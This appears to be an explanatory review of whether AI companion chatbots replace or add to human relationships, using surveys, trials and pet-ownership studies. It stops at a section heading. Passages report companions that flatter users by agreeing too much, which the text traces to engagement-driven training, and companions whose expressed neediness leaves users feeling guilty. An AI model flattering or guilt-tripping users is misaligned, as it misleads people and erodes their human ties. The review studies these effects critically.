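# Do AI companions substitute for or supplement human relationships? Evidence and study designs drawn from research on pets

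## AI companions, pets and the question they share

An AI companion is a chatbot that someone uses for ongoing, emotionally meaningful conversation. Some products are built for this. Replika, an app launched in 2017, gives users a character to talk to, and subscribers can choose whether it behaves as a friend, partner, spouse, sibling or mentor. Character.AI lets people chat with fictional personas or invent their own. Some people find the same kind of company in ChatGPT, which OpenAI sells mainly as an assistant for practical tasks. Psychologists have long argued over how strong bonds with pets affect owners' relationships with other people, and the same argument has now begun over chatbots.

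Researchers define "AI companion" differently. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) reserves the term for systems that companies build to support long-term bonds. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) includes any AI system that provides a person with companionship, whatever its designer intended. How people use chatbots favours the wider definition. *Digital Companionship* (Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 202 people who spent more than three hours a week with either ChatGPT or Replika, and interviewed 30 heavy users. Some people used Replika as a writing assistant, and some confided in ChatGPT. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) argues that emotional support often begins by accident, for instance when a worker asks for help with a tense email and then vents about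 a colleague. It cites company reports that class about 3% of interactions with ChatGPT and Claude as emotional support.

### How many people use one

Estimates of how many American adults use chatbots for companionship or emotional support range from a few per cent to more than a third, mostly because surveys word the question differently. In February 2026, 4% of US adults said they ever use chatbots for companionship and 10% for emotional support or advice (Pew Research Center, *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*, 2026). About one in five adults under 30 say they get emotional support from chatbots (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, 2026).

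*The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a May 2026 survey from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, classifies 27% of adult internet users as users of AI companions. The group includes anyone who had used a language model in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes. One of these was entertainment, which two thirds of the group reported. A fifth had turned to AI when lonely and 9% had used it for romantic chat, or roughly 5% and 2% of adult internet users. The loneliness figure is close to Pew's 4%.

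The highest estimate of adult use comes from Verasight's *Few Americans have used AI companion apps* (2026), a poll of 1,000 adults in which 35% said they had tried a companion app and 8% called themselves frequent users. Many of them probably had ChatGPT in mind, since 83% of AI companion users in the Elon survey had used ChatGPT in the previous six months and only 8% had used Character.AI. Far fewer people report a bond. Verasight's *Almost no one has bonded emotionally with an AI chatbot* (2025) reports that 6% of adults said they had felt an emotional or romantic connection with a chatbot. In the Elon survey, 31% of AI companion users, or about 8% of adult internet users, considered their chatbot a friend.

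The figures for teenagers vary even more. Common Sense Media's *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025), a survey of 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17, found that 72% had used an AI companion at least once and 52% did so at least a few times a month. De Freitas reports from the same survey that 13% did so daily. The questionnaire's definition of a companion included ChatGPT or Claude if teenagers used it as one. A few months later, Pew Research Center (2026) asked teenagers of the same ages about specific uses and found that 16% had used chatbots for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice.

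The newest survey, Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), also covers younger children. The polling firm SSRS questioned 1,204 American children aged 9 to 17 in March 2026. Among those who use AI, 37% had discussed their feelings or personal problems with it, a little under a third of all the children. When asked whom they would talk to first about such things, 56% chose a trusted adult, 32% a friend and 5% a chatbot.

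### Loneliness, isolation, support and attachment

Loneliness is the feeling that one's relationships fall short of what one wants. Social isolation means having few contacts and a small network, regardless of how one feels about it. A widow with two visitors a week may be isolated but content, and a student in a crowded dormitory may be lonely. Researchers usually measure loneliness with the UCLA Loneliness Scale, a standard questionnaire. Because a person can have one condition without the other, a companion could make someone feel less lonely while leaving them just as isolated, or more so.

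Social support is the help and comfort a person gets from others, or believes they could get. Researchers often measure the belief by asking people, for example, whether they can count on a particular person when things go wrong.

Attachment is a narrower idea. Attachment theory began as an account of the bond between infants and the adults who care for them, and psychologists later extended it to adult relationships. It holds that stress or discomfort drives people to seek out particular figures whom they see as reliable or protective. De Freitas lists four markers of such a bond:

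- **Proximity maintenance:** the person keeps wanting to be near the figure, physically or psychologically.
- **Separation distress:** absence or loss brings sadness, grief and longing.
- **Safe haven:** the person turns to the figure for comfort when upset.
- **Secure base:** the figure gives the person enough security to explore, pursue goals and act independently.

De Freitas finds signs of all four markers in people who use AI companions, though the evidence is thinnest for the secure base. That marker matters most for human relationships because a secure base should encourage its user to go back out to other people. Someone who uses a chatbot only as a haven might just keep turning to it.

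Pet researchers borrow the same terms. Pet attachment is the strength of a person's emotional bond with an animal, usually measured by questionnaire. It differs from pet ownership, since many people own pets they are not especially close to.

### Why pets are the natural comparison

Two thirds of American households have a pet, and more than 75% of dog and cat owners consider the animal a member of the family, according to the review *Furry Friends* (McConnell, Folmsbee and Aldstadt, 2025). In one of the studies it covers, owners rated the support they got from pets as equal to what they got from siblings or parents, and rated only best friends higher. Pets provide this support without speaking and without meeting the usual definitions of friendship, which involve mutual confidences and each party naming the other as a friend.

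McConnell and colleagues explain much of the effect by anthropomorphism, the habit of seeing human qualities such as thoughtfulness in nonhuman things. In an experiment they describe, people who felt lonely, or whom the researchers had made to feel lonely, attributed more supportive traits to things like greyhounds and alarm clocks. Lonely people should also readily see such traits in a program that asks about their day.

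Pets and chatbots also appeal to people for some of the same reasons. Both are available when friends are asleep or busy, and neither seems to pass judgement. Replika users in a study by Maples, Cerit and colleagues (2024), *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots*, gave both qualities, along with the chatbot's conversational ability, as reasons for treating it as a friend.

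In *Mourning the loss of AI companions* (2026), users rated a chatbot and a pet on the same scale. For the 2024 version of the paper, *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* by De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, the researchers first asked 101 members of Replika forums on Reddit about eight relationships, including those with a stranger, a close friend, a close family member, a favourite brand, a favourite app and their Replika. Participants rated how satisfied they were with each relationship and how far they could count on the other party, and picked one of seven pairs of overlapping circles to show how close they felt. On all three measures, Replika scored higher than every other relationship except the one with a close family member.

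A second survey asked 120 Replika users to imagine that something they valued had ceased to exist for good. On a 100-point scale of mourning, Replika averaged 64, second only to a pet at 75. A favourite brand scored 47, and the favourite app, car, voice assistant and game character also scored lower than Replika. However, participants expected to be about as disappointed at losing a favourite app as at losing Replika. Nearly all of them (98%) reported owning a pet, so few had to imagine having one.

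The researchers found these unusually devoted users in fan communities, and 37% of those in the first survey saw their Replika as a partner. The same people felt no closer to colleagues and acquaintances than to apps and brands, which led De Freitas and colleagues to suggest that they were more reclusive than average. De Freitas reports that when the team put similar questions to ChatGPT users, the chatbot ranked below every human relationship. The Replika rankings show how strong the bond can become, but they are little evidence of how strong it usually is.

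### What the comparison captures and what it misses

De Freitas compares five kinds of attachment target on seven features, each chosen because it should strengthen the bond. The classification is based on how targets appear to people, so a "sentient" target is one that people perceive as having an inner life, whether or not it does.

| Feature | Objects | Celebrities | Pets | Humans | AI companions |
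|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal (responds to the person) | – | – | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Empathetic | – | – | – | Yes | Yes |
| Available on demand | Yes | – | Yes | – | Yes |
| Sentient | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Validating | – | – | – | Yes | Yes |
| Non-judgmental | – | – | Yes | – | Yes |
| Elicits caregiving | – | – | Yes | Yes | Yes |

"Yes" means that the feature is typical of the class, and a dash means that it is weak, marginal or missing. The classes are ideal types, so an individual pet or chatbot may not fit the pattern. In this scheme, an AI companion has the constant availability of a pet and the apparent empathy of a person, and De Freitas predicts that this combination will produce unusually strong attachment.

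All seven features describe what goes on between the person and the target, and they leave out much of what could change the person's other relationships. A pet has a body, and someone has to feed it, clean up after it and pay the vet. McConnell and colleagues note that dog owners get more exercise than people without dogs. A chatbot needs nothing, although it can generate text that expresses need. Knox and colleagues describe Replika users who feel guilty about leaving an account idle, and De Freitas bases a wider account of caregiving on such feelings.

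Neighbours can also see a dog, and McConnell and colleagues count new social connections and matchmaking among the indirect benefits of animals. People mostly talk to a chatbot alone, on a phone. Manoli and colleagues cite research in which Replika users hesitated to disclose the relationship and met with negative reactions when others found out. A chatbot therefore lacks the most obvious way a pet could help its owner meet people.

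Language may be the largest difference between pets and AI companions. A dog cannot advise its owner on how to make up with a sister. In the Elon survey, 53% of AI companion users turned to AI for advice on difficult situations with other people, and 39% had told it things they would not tell anyone else. They might otherwise have had these conversations with a friend. Even solid proof that pets take nothing away from human relationships would apply only partly to chatbots, because a pet cannot take a friend's place in such conversations.

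A chatbot also tends to agree with its user. A pet accepts its owner silently, but a chatbot can endorse a specific claim, such as that the user's boyfriend started an argument. Thirty-five percent of AI companion users told the Imagining the Digital Future Center that their chatbot sometimes agrees with them too much. Shi and colleagues attribute this tendency partly to companies measuring success by time spent and return visits, which gives them a reason to train systems that flatter users.

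Those companies can also change the companion overnight. In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, and the company responded by removing erotic roleplay for users everywhere. De Freitas and colleagues analysed 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit around the change. Negative posts rose from about 23 to 141 a day, and positive posts from 24 to 60. In late March the company let users who had signed up before February restore the old version. Michael Robb, co-author of the 2025 Common Sense survey, recounts that Character.AI barred minors from open-ended chat in November 2025 after lawsuits that alleged links to teenage suicides. Pet owners know roughly when to expect a pet's death, whereas an AI companion has no natural lifespan, as Knox and colleagues point out, but can disappear when a company retires the product.

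### Two views of what a companion does

Pet researchers have contrasted two accounts of pets and human relationships. In the first, people turn to pets because human company is missing or has let them down, so a close bond with a pet goes with poorer human relationships and may help keep them poor. In the second, support from a pet adds to support from people, and an owner can have plenty of both. McConnell and colleagues favor the second, based on tests in which pets improved well-being beyond what human support contributed. Their review also describes a 1990 study in which many older Americans said a pet made up for friends and spouses they had lost. That finding fits neither account neatly, because the pets substituted for people who were already gone and did not displace anyone.

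The public debate about chatbots is divided in the same way. In Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions*, the organisation's founder, James Steyer, describes "a generation that's replacing human connection with machines". Some users take the other side. *User Experiences of Social Support From Companion Chatbots in Everyday Contexts* (Ta, Griffith and colleagues, 2020) quotes an app reviewer who recommends Replika for times when friends are busy.

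Two surveys can be cited for opposite answers, but neither shows what would have happened without AI companions. A third of the teenagers in the 2025 Common Sense survey had chosen an AI companion over a real person for an important or serious conversation. In the Elon survey, 59% of AI companion users would rather talk with friends and family, 27% valued both similarly and 11% preferred AI. A teenager who took a problem to a chatbot might otherwise have taken it to a friend the next day, or to nobody at all. For chatbots as for dogs, the question is whether people end up with less contact with other people, and less support from them, than they would have had otherwise.

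## What counts as replacing and what counts as adding

Let H(1) be the hours a week that a person would spend with other people if they had an AI companion, and H(0) the hours the same person would spend with people if they did not. The companion substitutes for human contact if H(1) − H(0) is below zero. A student who sees friends for eight hours a week, but would have seen them for ten without the chatbot, has lost two hours to it, even if eight hours is more than most of her classmates manage. A widower with a chatbot who sees people for two hours a week has lost no time with people if he would have seen them for two hours without it.

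Nobody can observe how much human contact the same person has in the same week both with and without a companion. A survey can compare users with non-users, but these are different people. Following one person before and after they download an app compares different times, and the download may follow a change such as a breakup. A randomised trial solves the problem for groups. Because companions are assigned at random, the average contact of people without one is a fair estimate of what the others would have had without one.

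*Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026) set out in advance what each answer would look like in such a trial. The plan was to ask half of a large sample of French adults to have a personal conversation with an AI tool every day for 28 days, while the other half carried on as usual. If AI strengthens human relationships, the people who talk to it should eat fewer meals alone, meet friends and relatives more often and be more likely to have someone to rely on. If it replaces human contact, all of these should move the other way. *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026) reports that the AI group ate more dinners alone. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) puts the sample at 12,365 and reports that the AI group also spent less time in person with friends and family. On average, then, H(1) − H(0)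 was negative. Strictly, the trial measured the effect of asking people to talk to AI, since the control group could use AI too.

H(0) also depends on what "without" means. Someone who gives up Replika might phone a sister, watch television or open ChatGPT. Knox and colleagues judge a companion's harm against realistic alternatives, including a world where it does not exist and one where its makers designed it differently. These comparisons need different experiments. In a four-week trial with 981 people, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) varied whether the chatbot used text or one of two voices and whether conversations were personal, and measured how much participants socialised with real people. Because every participant used a chatbot, the trial can show whether one kind of chatbot reduces contact more than another, but not whether having a chatbot reduces contact at all.

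### Filling a gap or taking time

Compensation means the companion fills a gap that no person would have filled. A nurse who talks to a chatbot at four in the morning, when everyone she knows is asleep, gets something she would otherwise have gone without, and her H(1) equals her H(0). Supplementing is broader and includes any case in which the companion adds support while contact with people stays the same or grows. Someone who discusses a job offer with both a friend and a chatbot is supplementing, because the friend was available and still heard about it.

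AI companions can substitute for human relationships through displacement, when time with the companion replaces time with people. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), a study of young adults in romantic relationships with AI, describes participants who spent more and more time with their companions at the expense of friends. Substitution can also happen without displacement. The study proposes that a partner who is always available and accommodating may make the compromises of human relationships feel less worthwhile. Someone who feels this way might turn down an invitation and spend the evening on something unrelated to the chatbot.

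A larger experiment on general AI use found signs of both kinds of substitution. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 625 regular ChatGPT users give up AI assistants for either one day or fourteen. The fourteen-day group saw more people in person than the one-day group, and their loneliness fell more. When asked how their social lives had changed, 9.2% of the fourteen-day group mentioned more free time or fewer distractions, which fits displacement. Another 7.7% said they had gone to friends, family or colleagues for help or company that they would normally have sought from AI. This second kind of substitution can reduce time with people by more than the time spent using the chatbot, because a question that ChatGPT answers in one minute might have started a half-hour conversation with a colleague.

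Zhao and colleagues also considered the opposite possibility, that AI speeds up work and so frees time for other people. Their participants did not work noticeably longer without ChatGPT, so there is little sign that it had been freeing up their time. The experiment roughly measures H(0) − H(1), but for AI assistants in general rather than companions, since 84% of participants used ChatGPT mostly for productivity. It also detects only changes that appear within two weeks of stopping. If a user had let a friendship lapse over two years of heavy use, two weeks without ChatGPT might not revive it.

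### The economist's test

Economists call two goods substitutes if making one cheaper lowers demand for the other, and complements if it raises demand. People often mistake one for the other. Gentzkow (2006), in *Valuing New Goods in a Model with Complementarities*, recalls that American record companies in the 1920s fought radio in court because they believed broadcasts were hurting record sales. Airplay turned out to increase sales, and by the 1950s the companies were bribing disc jockeys to play their songs.

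In Gentzkow's model, one good replaces another if having it makes the other less valuable to the same person, and adds to it if having it makes the other more valuable. The same reasoning applies to AI companions. An evening with friends may be worth more to someone who has used a chatbot to rehearse an apology, and less to someone who has already talked through the day's troubles with one.

A direct application of the economist's test would check whether people saw less of their friends after Replika cut its subscription price. This test covers different people from H(1) − H(0), because a price cut changes the behaviour of those who were undecided about subscribing. It would reveal little about a devoted user who would have paid double.

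The test can also count compensation as substitution. Suppose a close friend moves abroad, making visits much more expensive, and the person left behind starts talking to a chatbot in the evenings. Demand for the chatbot has risen because the price of seeing the friend has risen, so the two are substitutes in the economist's sense. But if the person would otherwise have spent those evenings alone, the chatbot has not reduced their human contact.

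### Why a correlation cannot decide

A survey can't show whether companions replace time with people or add to it just by checking whether those who spend more time with a companion spend more or less time with other people. An invented example shows why. Let s be a person's sociability, with −1 for reserved, 0 for average and 1 for sociable. Without a companion, each person would spend 10 + 4s hours a week with people, or 6, 10 and 14 hours respectively.

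Suppose sociable people like talking to anyone, chatbots included, so a person with sociability s spends C = 2 + 1.5s hours a week with a companion. If each companion hour removes one hour with people, weekly hours with people are H = 10 + 4s − C. Now suppose instead that reserved people use companions most, so C = 2 − 1.5s, and that each companion hour adds half an hour with people, perhaps because the chatbot helps its user make plans. Then H = 10 + 4s + 0.5C.

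| Weekly hours (invented) | Reserved (s = −1) | Average (s = 0) | Sociable (s = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| With people, if nobody had a companion | 6 | 10 | 14 |
| With the companion, if sociable people use it most | 0.5 | 2 | 3.5 |
| With people, if each companion hour removes an hour | 5.5 | 8 | 10.5 |
| With the companion, if reserved people use it most | 3.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| With people, if each companion hour adds half an hour | 7.75 | 11 | 14.25 |

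When sociable people are the heaviest users, a survey would show about 1.7 more hours with people for each extra hour with the companion, even though each companion hour has replaced an hour of human contact. When reserved people are the heaviest users, the survey would show about 2.2 fewer hours with people for each companion hour, even though the companion has increased everyone's contact. Both errors come from selection, because sociability affects both how much people use the companion and how much they see others.

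Adjusting for sociability would help if researchers could measure it well and if equally sociable people used companions to different degrees for reasons unrelated to their social lives. In the invented example, everyone with the same sociability has the same companion hours, so there is nothing left to compare. In real surveys, people with the same sociability score may still differ in companion hours, but part of that variation may reflect differences in sociability that the questionnaire missed.

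Gentzkow's study of the *Washington Post* shows how this problem can reverse a conclusion. He estimated that closing the paper's free website would have brought the print edition 27,000 more readers a day, and that the site was costing the print edition about $5.5 million a year. A simple analysis that did not account for some people liking news more than others suggested instead that the site added $10.5 million a year to print profits, because people who read the website were also more likely to read the paper. Pires et al. (2025), in *Patterns of substitution among newspapers in Norway*, also found that pairs of newspapers were overwhelmingly substitutes, even though the same readers may like several.

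Gentzkow separated shared tastes from a real effect in two ways. First, he looked for something that made the website easier to use without making the printed paper more attractive, such as internet access at work. Second, he compared the same readers on different days. A news enthusiast who treats the two as substitutes will read both often but tend to alternate between them, whereas one who finds that each improves the other will read both on some days and neither on others. Comparing the same people on different days could also show whether they see less of their friends on evenings they spend with a chatbot. But a bad day at work might lead someone both to use a chatbot and to cancel dinner, so the chatbot would not necessarily be the cause.

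Pet researchers have used correlations to answer a similar question. In *Similarities and differences between dog–human and human–human relationships*, Turcsán, Ujfalussy and colleagues (2025) found that owners' ratings of their dogs were either uncorrelated or positively correlated with their ratings of the people closest to them, and concluded that dogs complement human relationships rather than compensate for them. But owners who feel warmly towards everyone would produce a positive correlation even if walking the dog had replaced evenings with friends. A negative correlation would have been just as ambiguous, since people with unsupportive families may rely on a dog without seeing their families less.

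### Contact and wellbeing

Less human contact does not have to mean lower wellbeing. Let W(c, h) be a person's wellbeing, where c is 1 if they have a companion and 0 if they do not, and h is their weekly contact with people. The total effect of the companion is W(1, H(1)) − W(0, H(0)), and it splits into two parts:

- The direct part, W(1, H(0)) − W(0, H(0)), is what the companion would do for the person if their human contact stayed exactly as it would have been without it.
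- The part that runs through human contact, W(1, H(1)) − W(1, H(0)), is what the change in contact then adds or takes away.

McConnell and colleagues' evidence that pets improve wellbeing beyond what human support contributes concerns pets' direct effect on wellbeing. Pets could produce this result even if they reduced their owners' contact with people, as long as the direct benefit was large enough.

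The invented numbers below describe a sociable user and an isolated one, with wellbeing in arbitrary points. Both lose some human contact. An hour with people adds more to the isolated user's wellbeing because they have so few such hours, and they also benefit more directly from the companion because they have less support from anyone else.

| Invented example | Sociable user | Isolated user |
|---|---|---|
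| Hours with people without the companion, H(0) | 20 | 3 |
| Hours with people with the companion, H(1) | 16 | 2 |
| Wellbeing per hour with people | 1 point | 2 points |
| Part through human contact | −4 | −2 |
| Direct part | +1 | +4 |
| Total effect on wellbeing | −3 | +2 |

The companion substitutes for human contact in both cases, but only the sociable user is worse off. A trial that enrolled three isolated users for every two sociable ones would show an average effect on wellbeing of zero. If the isolated user lost a second hour of human contact, their net gain would disappear, and if they lost a third, they would be worse off than before.

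It is unclear whether isolated people who use AI companions benefit from them. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a study of first-year students at the University of British Columbia. In it, the psychologist Elizabeth Dunn cautions that students have many opportunities to socialise, which leaves open whether companions would do more for isolated people. But Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* reports that, among users with small social networks, those who sought emotional support from companions had lower wellbeing. The companions may have harmed them, or people who were already struggling may have sought more support.

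Researchers have begun to estimate the two parts separately. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) attributed most of the link between heavy Character.AI use and lower wellbeing to less time with people in person, though their data are correlational. Zhao and colleagues randomised AI use and found that time spent socialising and satisfaction with it each accounted for part of the fall in loneliness among people who gave up AI. But they randomised only who gave up AI. Participants chose how much to socialise, and those whose loneliness was already easing may have gone out more.

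### Questions hidden in the word "replace"

Hours spent with other people are the easiest thing to count, and shared meals are a simple proxy for them. In *Les malheurs du dîneur solitaire*, Prati and Senik (2026) analysed a question added to a French quarterly survey in 2025, which asked how many lunches and dinners people had eaten with others in the past week. The answers correlated strongly with life satisfaction, happiness, depression and loneliness. But a person's relationships can change in other ways while the number of meals they share stays the same.

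The number of people someone sees can change without a similar change in the time they spend with people. In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, people who gave up AI for fourteen days interacted with more people in person. They also spent more time socialising, but the average increase over the fortnight could have been due to chance. The gap between the groups did widen as the days went by. Many of the extra contacts may have been brief, such as a question to a colleague. Using an AI companion could cause someone to lose touch with acquaintances while still spending as many evenings with their partner.

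A friendship can also become less close without taking up less time. Knox and colleagues list a decline in the depth or mutuality of human bonds as a separate harm from losing one's place in a group. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, reports experiments in which flattering AI changed how users approached their closest relationships. Rankings of closeness do not measure such a decline, because Replika users who rate the app as closer than a close friend may be as close to that friend as before.

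Turcsán and colleagues cite a study by Kurdek in which dog owners under emotional stress were more likely to turn to their dogs than to close relatives, children or best friends, though this was not true of romantic partners. Someone who first seeks comfort from a dog may still phone a friend later to talk the problem over, but after a long conversation with a chatbot, the call may seem unnecessary. The two friends might still have lunch every week, but one would no longer hear about the other's troubles.

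De Freitas suggests that people may also redirect the care they give, so that a user who feels responsible for a chatbot may have less care left for people. De Freitas predicts that feelings of responsibility, and guilt about leaving the chatbot, will help explain why some users withdraw from other people, even after researchers account for the comfort those users receive. Nobody has tested this yet. If the prediction is right, the people who lose most could be those the user used to look after.

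The calculation of the user's own wellbeing leaves out friends and family. Zhang and colleagues point out that when someone gives time and attention to a companion instead of to relatives or friends, those people lose company and support, and that many such losses could weaken the networks and trust on which communities depend. Suppose the isolated user in the invented example lost a weekly hour on the phone with a brother, and the call was worth 3 points to the brother. The user gains 2 points and the brother loses 3, so together they are worse off. The brother might instead be relieved if the calls had become a burden. Fréget and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues surveyed only the people in their trials, so their results do not include any such effects on relatives and friends.

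## Why surveys of pet owners disagree about loneliness

Psychologists have compared the loneliness of pet owners and other people for more than thirty years and still disagree about which group is lonelier. In *Loneliness and Pet Ownership among Single Women*, Zasloff and Kidd (1994) surveyed 148 women students, 59 with pets and 89 without, and found no significant difference in loneliness. Women who lived entirely alone were lonelier than those who lived with a pet, other people or both. Zasloff and Kidd concluded that a pet can reduce loneliness, especially for women living alone, and make up for a lack of human company. But they did not track whether any woman's loneliness fell. Women who live alone with a pet may differ in other ways from those without one, such as having a steadier income, and those differences could explain why they were less lonely.

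### What the surveys found

*Pet ownership, loneliness, and social isolation* (Kretzler, König and Hajek, 2022) reviewed 24 observational studies, all from high-income countries. Most of the pre-pandemic studies of adults found no significant difference in loneliness between owners and non-owners, but in those of children and teenagers, owners tended to be less lonely. The table lists ten of the 24 studies.

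| Sample | Measure | Owners compared with non-owners |
|---|---|---|
| 132 Canadians living alone | UCLA Loneliness Scale | No significant difference |
| 12,093 Norwegians aged 65 and over | One question on loneliness | 16.5% of lonely people had a pet, against 18% of the others |
| 1,160 Germans aged 65 and over | Loneliness and isolation scales | Dog owners less isolated, and perhaps less lonely; cat owners no different |
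| 11,233 Japanese aged 65 to 84 | Contact with others less than once a week | Current and past owners less isolated |
| 5,210 English adults over 50 | Three UCLA questions | Lonelier |
| 293 rural American teenagers | UCLA Loneliness Scale | Less lonely |
| 384 Australians living alone, in lockdown | Three UCLA questions | Dog owners less lonely; cat owners no different |
| 5,926 British adults, in lockdown | Three UCLA questions | Less lonely |
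| 473 older Americans, before and during the pandemic | Three questions | No significant difference |
| 263 Australians, in the pandemic | UCLA Loneliness Scale | No significant difference |

The German and Japanese studies bear most directly on whether pets replace people, because they were the only two pre-pandemic studies of adults that measured social isolation. In both, owners were less isolated, the opposite of what we would expect if pets replaced people. But the Japanese study grouped past owners with current ones, so some people in the less isolated group had no pet at the time. People who have always been sociable and active may also be more likely to have kept a dog at some point.

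Some studies suggest that pets matter most to people who live alone. Among 830 older patients of American primary-care practices, those who lived alone had much lower odds of loneliness if they had a pet. Reviewers describe the study's overall result differently. Kretzler and colleagues record no significant difference between owners and non-owners, whereas *Is Pet Ownership Helpful in Reducing the Risk and Severity of Geriatric Depression?* reports, for what appears to be the same study, that owners were 36% less likely to say they were lonely. In the Canadian study of people living alone, owning a pet went with less loneliness among people who had plenty of support from others, so pets did not seem to make up for missing friends.

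### Surveys in which owners were lonelier

*Does owning a pet protect older people against loneliness?* (Pikhartova, Bowling and Victor, 2014) used a national study in England that questioned the same people every two years. In 2010, the odds of being lonely were 1.24 times as high for pet owners as for others, after adjustment for age, income, health, marital status and social life. About a fifth of the sample was lonely, so this corresponds to roughly 23% of owners and just under 20% of non-owners. Male owners and non-owners were about equally lonely, so the whole difference came from women.

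Pikhartova and colleagues then tried to find out whether loneliness or pet ownership came first. Women who had a pet in 2001 had 1.4 to 1.8 times the odds of being lonely in each later survey between 2004 and 2010. Women who were lonely in 2004, 2006 or 2008 had 1.3 to 1.8 times the odds of having a pet in 2010. Each predicted the other about equally well. The study recorded pet ownership only in 2001 and 2010, and did not measure loneliness with this scale until 2004. A woman who got a cat in 1995 because she was lonely, and was still lonely in 2004, therefore looks the same in the data as a woman who became lonely after getting one.

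*Companion Animal Relationships and Adolescent Loneliness during COVID-19* (Mueller, Richer and colleagues, 2021) found that teenagers' loneliness rose more during the pandemic if they had a pet. The researchers surveyed 1,033 pupils at middle schools in the north-eastern United States in late 2019 and tried to reach them again in June and July 2020. Owners and non-owners were about equally lonely in 2019, but by the summer of 2020 owners scored 0.16 points higher on a three-point scale than non-owners who had started out equally lonely. Only 318 pupils answered both times, and 65% of those were girls, compared with half of the original group. How pupils were coping with the lockdown may have affected whether they answered again.

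One result from this survey is weak evidence that pets replace human company. In 2020, pet owners were less likely than other pupils to cope with stress by spending time with family and more likely to cope by being alone. The groups had not differed in these ways in 2019. But Mueller and colleagues compared the groups on ten ways of coping other than spending time with a pet, and only three differences were statistically significant, none by much. With that many comparisons, one or two such results can easily arise by chance.

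A Canadian survey from the pandemic also found that pet owners were lonelier than people without pets. Gagne and Amiot, who worked on the survey, write in *Do pets really make us happier?* (2025) that the result surprised them. The gap was small. In *Pet ownership and psychological well-being during the COVID-19 pandemic*, women with pets averaged 2.31 on the loneliness scale and women without pets 2.19, while men with pets averaged 2.27 and men without pets 2.26. Pet ownership accounted for about 0.3% of the variation in loneliness.

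### Small samples and a large null result

Surveys disagree partly because small studies often miss small differences. A comparison of 59 owners with 89 non-owners, like Zasloff and Kidd's, would miss a true difference of a third of a standard deviation about half the time. The standard deviation measures how widely people's scores spread around the average. The number of small studies that found "no significant difference" is therefore weak evidence on whether pets have a modest effect.

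*Factors of pet ownership associated with human health* (Marti, Hediger and colleagues, 2026) analyses a 2021 survey of 2,328 adults drawn at random from Switzerland's national population register. The estimated difference in loneliness between people with and without an animal at home was −0.01 points on a five-point scale (95% confidence interval −0.11 to 0.09). The standard deviation was about 1.1, so an average difference larger than a tenth of a standard deviation in either direction is very unlikely. Owners and non-owners also reported about the same amount of practical help from other people.

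The Swiss survey measured loneliness with a single question about how often people felt isolated from others. Someone with a dog might feel just as isolated from people but be less troubled by it, and this question could miss that change. The survey also gives only an average, so a null result could mean that pets make little difference to anyone, that they help some owners and burden others, or that they help but the people who get them would otherwise be lonelier than those who don't.

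### Who gets a pet and who can keep one

If lonely people are more likely to get pets, owners can be lonelier than non-owners even though their pets help them. Suppose that 200 people in a town of 1,000 are lonely. Of these, 80 get a pet, and so do 200 of the 800 people who are not lonely. If the pets relieve loneliness in a quarter of the 80 lonely owners, 60 of the 280 owners (21%) are still lonely, compared with 120 of the 720 non-owners (17%).

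| Invented example | With a pet | Without a pet |
|---|---|---|
| People | 280 | 720 |
| Lonely at the start | 80 | 120 |
| Lonely after some of the pets have helped | 60 | 120 |
| Share still lonely | 21% | 17% |

The odds of loneliness are now 1.36 times as high among owners as among non-owners, close to Pikhartova and colleagues' figures for women. Their results are therefore compatible with pets helping many people, and equally with pets helping nobody if lonely people are somewhat more likely to get one.

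Selection also works in the opposite direction, because keeping a pet takes money, health and a suitable home. In an Australian panel study, *Dog, cat, bird, fish, and other pet ownership and mortality*, owners were younger than non-owners, more often married, better off financially and less often disabled. These differences should make owners look less lonely, whatever their pets do for them. Yet they were also more likely to have anxiety or depression and less likely to feel happy.

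Which kind of selection is stronger probably depends on the sample. In a survey of older women, many of them widowed, loneliness may be a common reason for getting a cat. Children seldom decide alone whether the family gets a dog, so ownership depends less on the child's loneliness and more on the parents' income and housing. That could partly explain why American teenagers with pets looked less lonely than those without before the pandemic, although Mueller and colleagues note that families differ in how much say the child has.

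A landlord can forbid a dog, and a frail person may be unable to walk one, but hardly anything prevents the same people from using a chatbot. Health and money should therefore have less influence on who uses AI companions than on who owns pets, and so do less to offset the tendency of lonely people to seek companions. A survey finding that chatbot users are lonelier than other people would be even weaker evidence that chatbots cause harm than the English figures are that pets do.

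### Dogs, cats and everything else

Many surveys put all pets in one category. Dogs need to go out every day, which often takes their owners past the neighbours, whereas a cat or a goldfish does not bring its owner into contact with anyone. In the German study and the Australian lockdown study, dog owners had better results than people without dogs, but cat owners did not. Mueller and colleagues found that before the pandemic, pupils with dogs were less lonely than pupils with other pets. If only dogs reduced loneliness, a survey in which half the owners had dogs would show half the effect, and a small study would probably not detect it.

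The evidence for this explanation is patchy. Three of the studies that Kretzler and colleagues reviewed compared types of owner directly and found no difference in loneliness. In a survey of 5,061 owners during the pandemic, cat owners were less likely than dog owners to feel isolated. Dog owners may also differ from cat owners before they get a pet, since they need to be fit enough for the walks. The American study *Demographic and contextual factors as moderators of the relationship between pet ownership and health* concludes that researchers should not pool species, and that owners differ systematically from non-owners in family composition, employment and housing. Analysing dog and cat owners separately avoids pooling species but does not remove these differences between owners and non-owners.

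### What statistical adjustment changes

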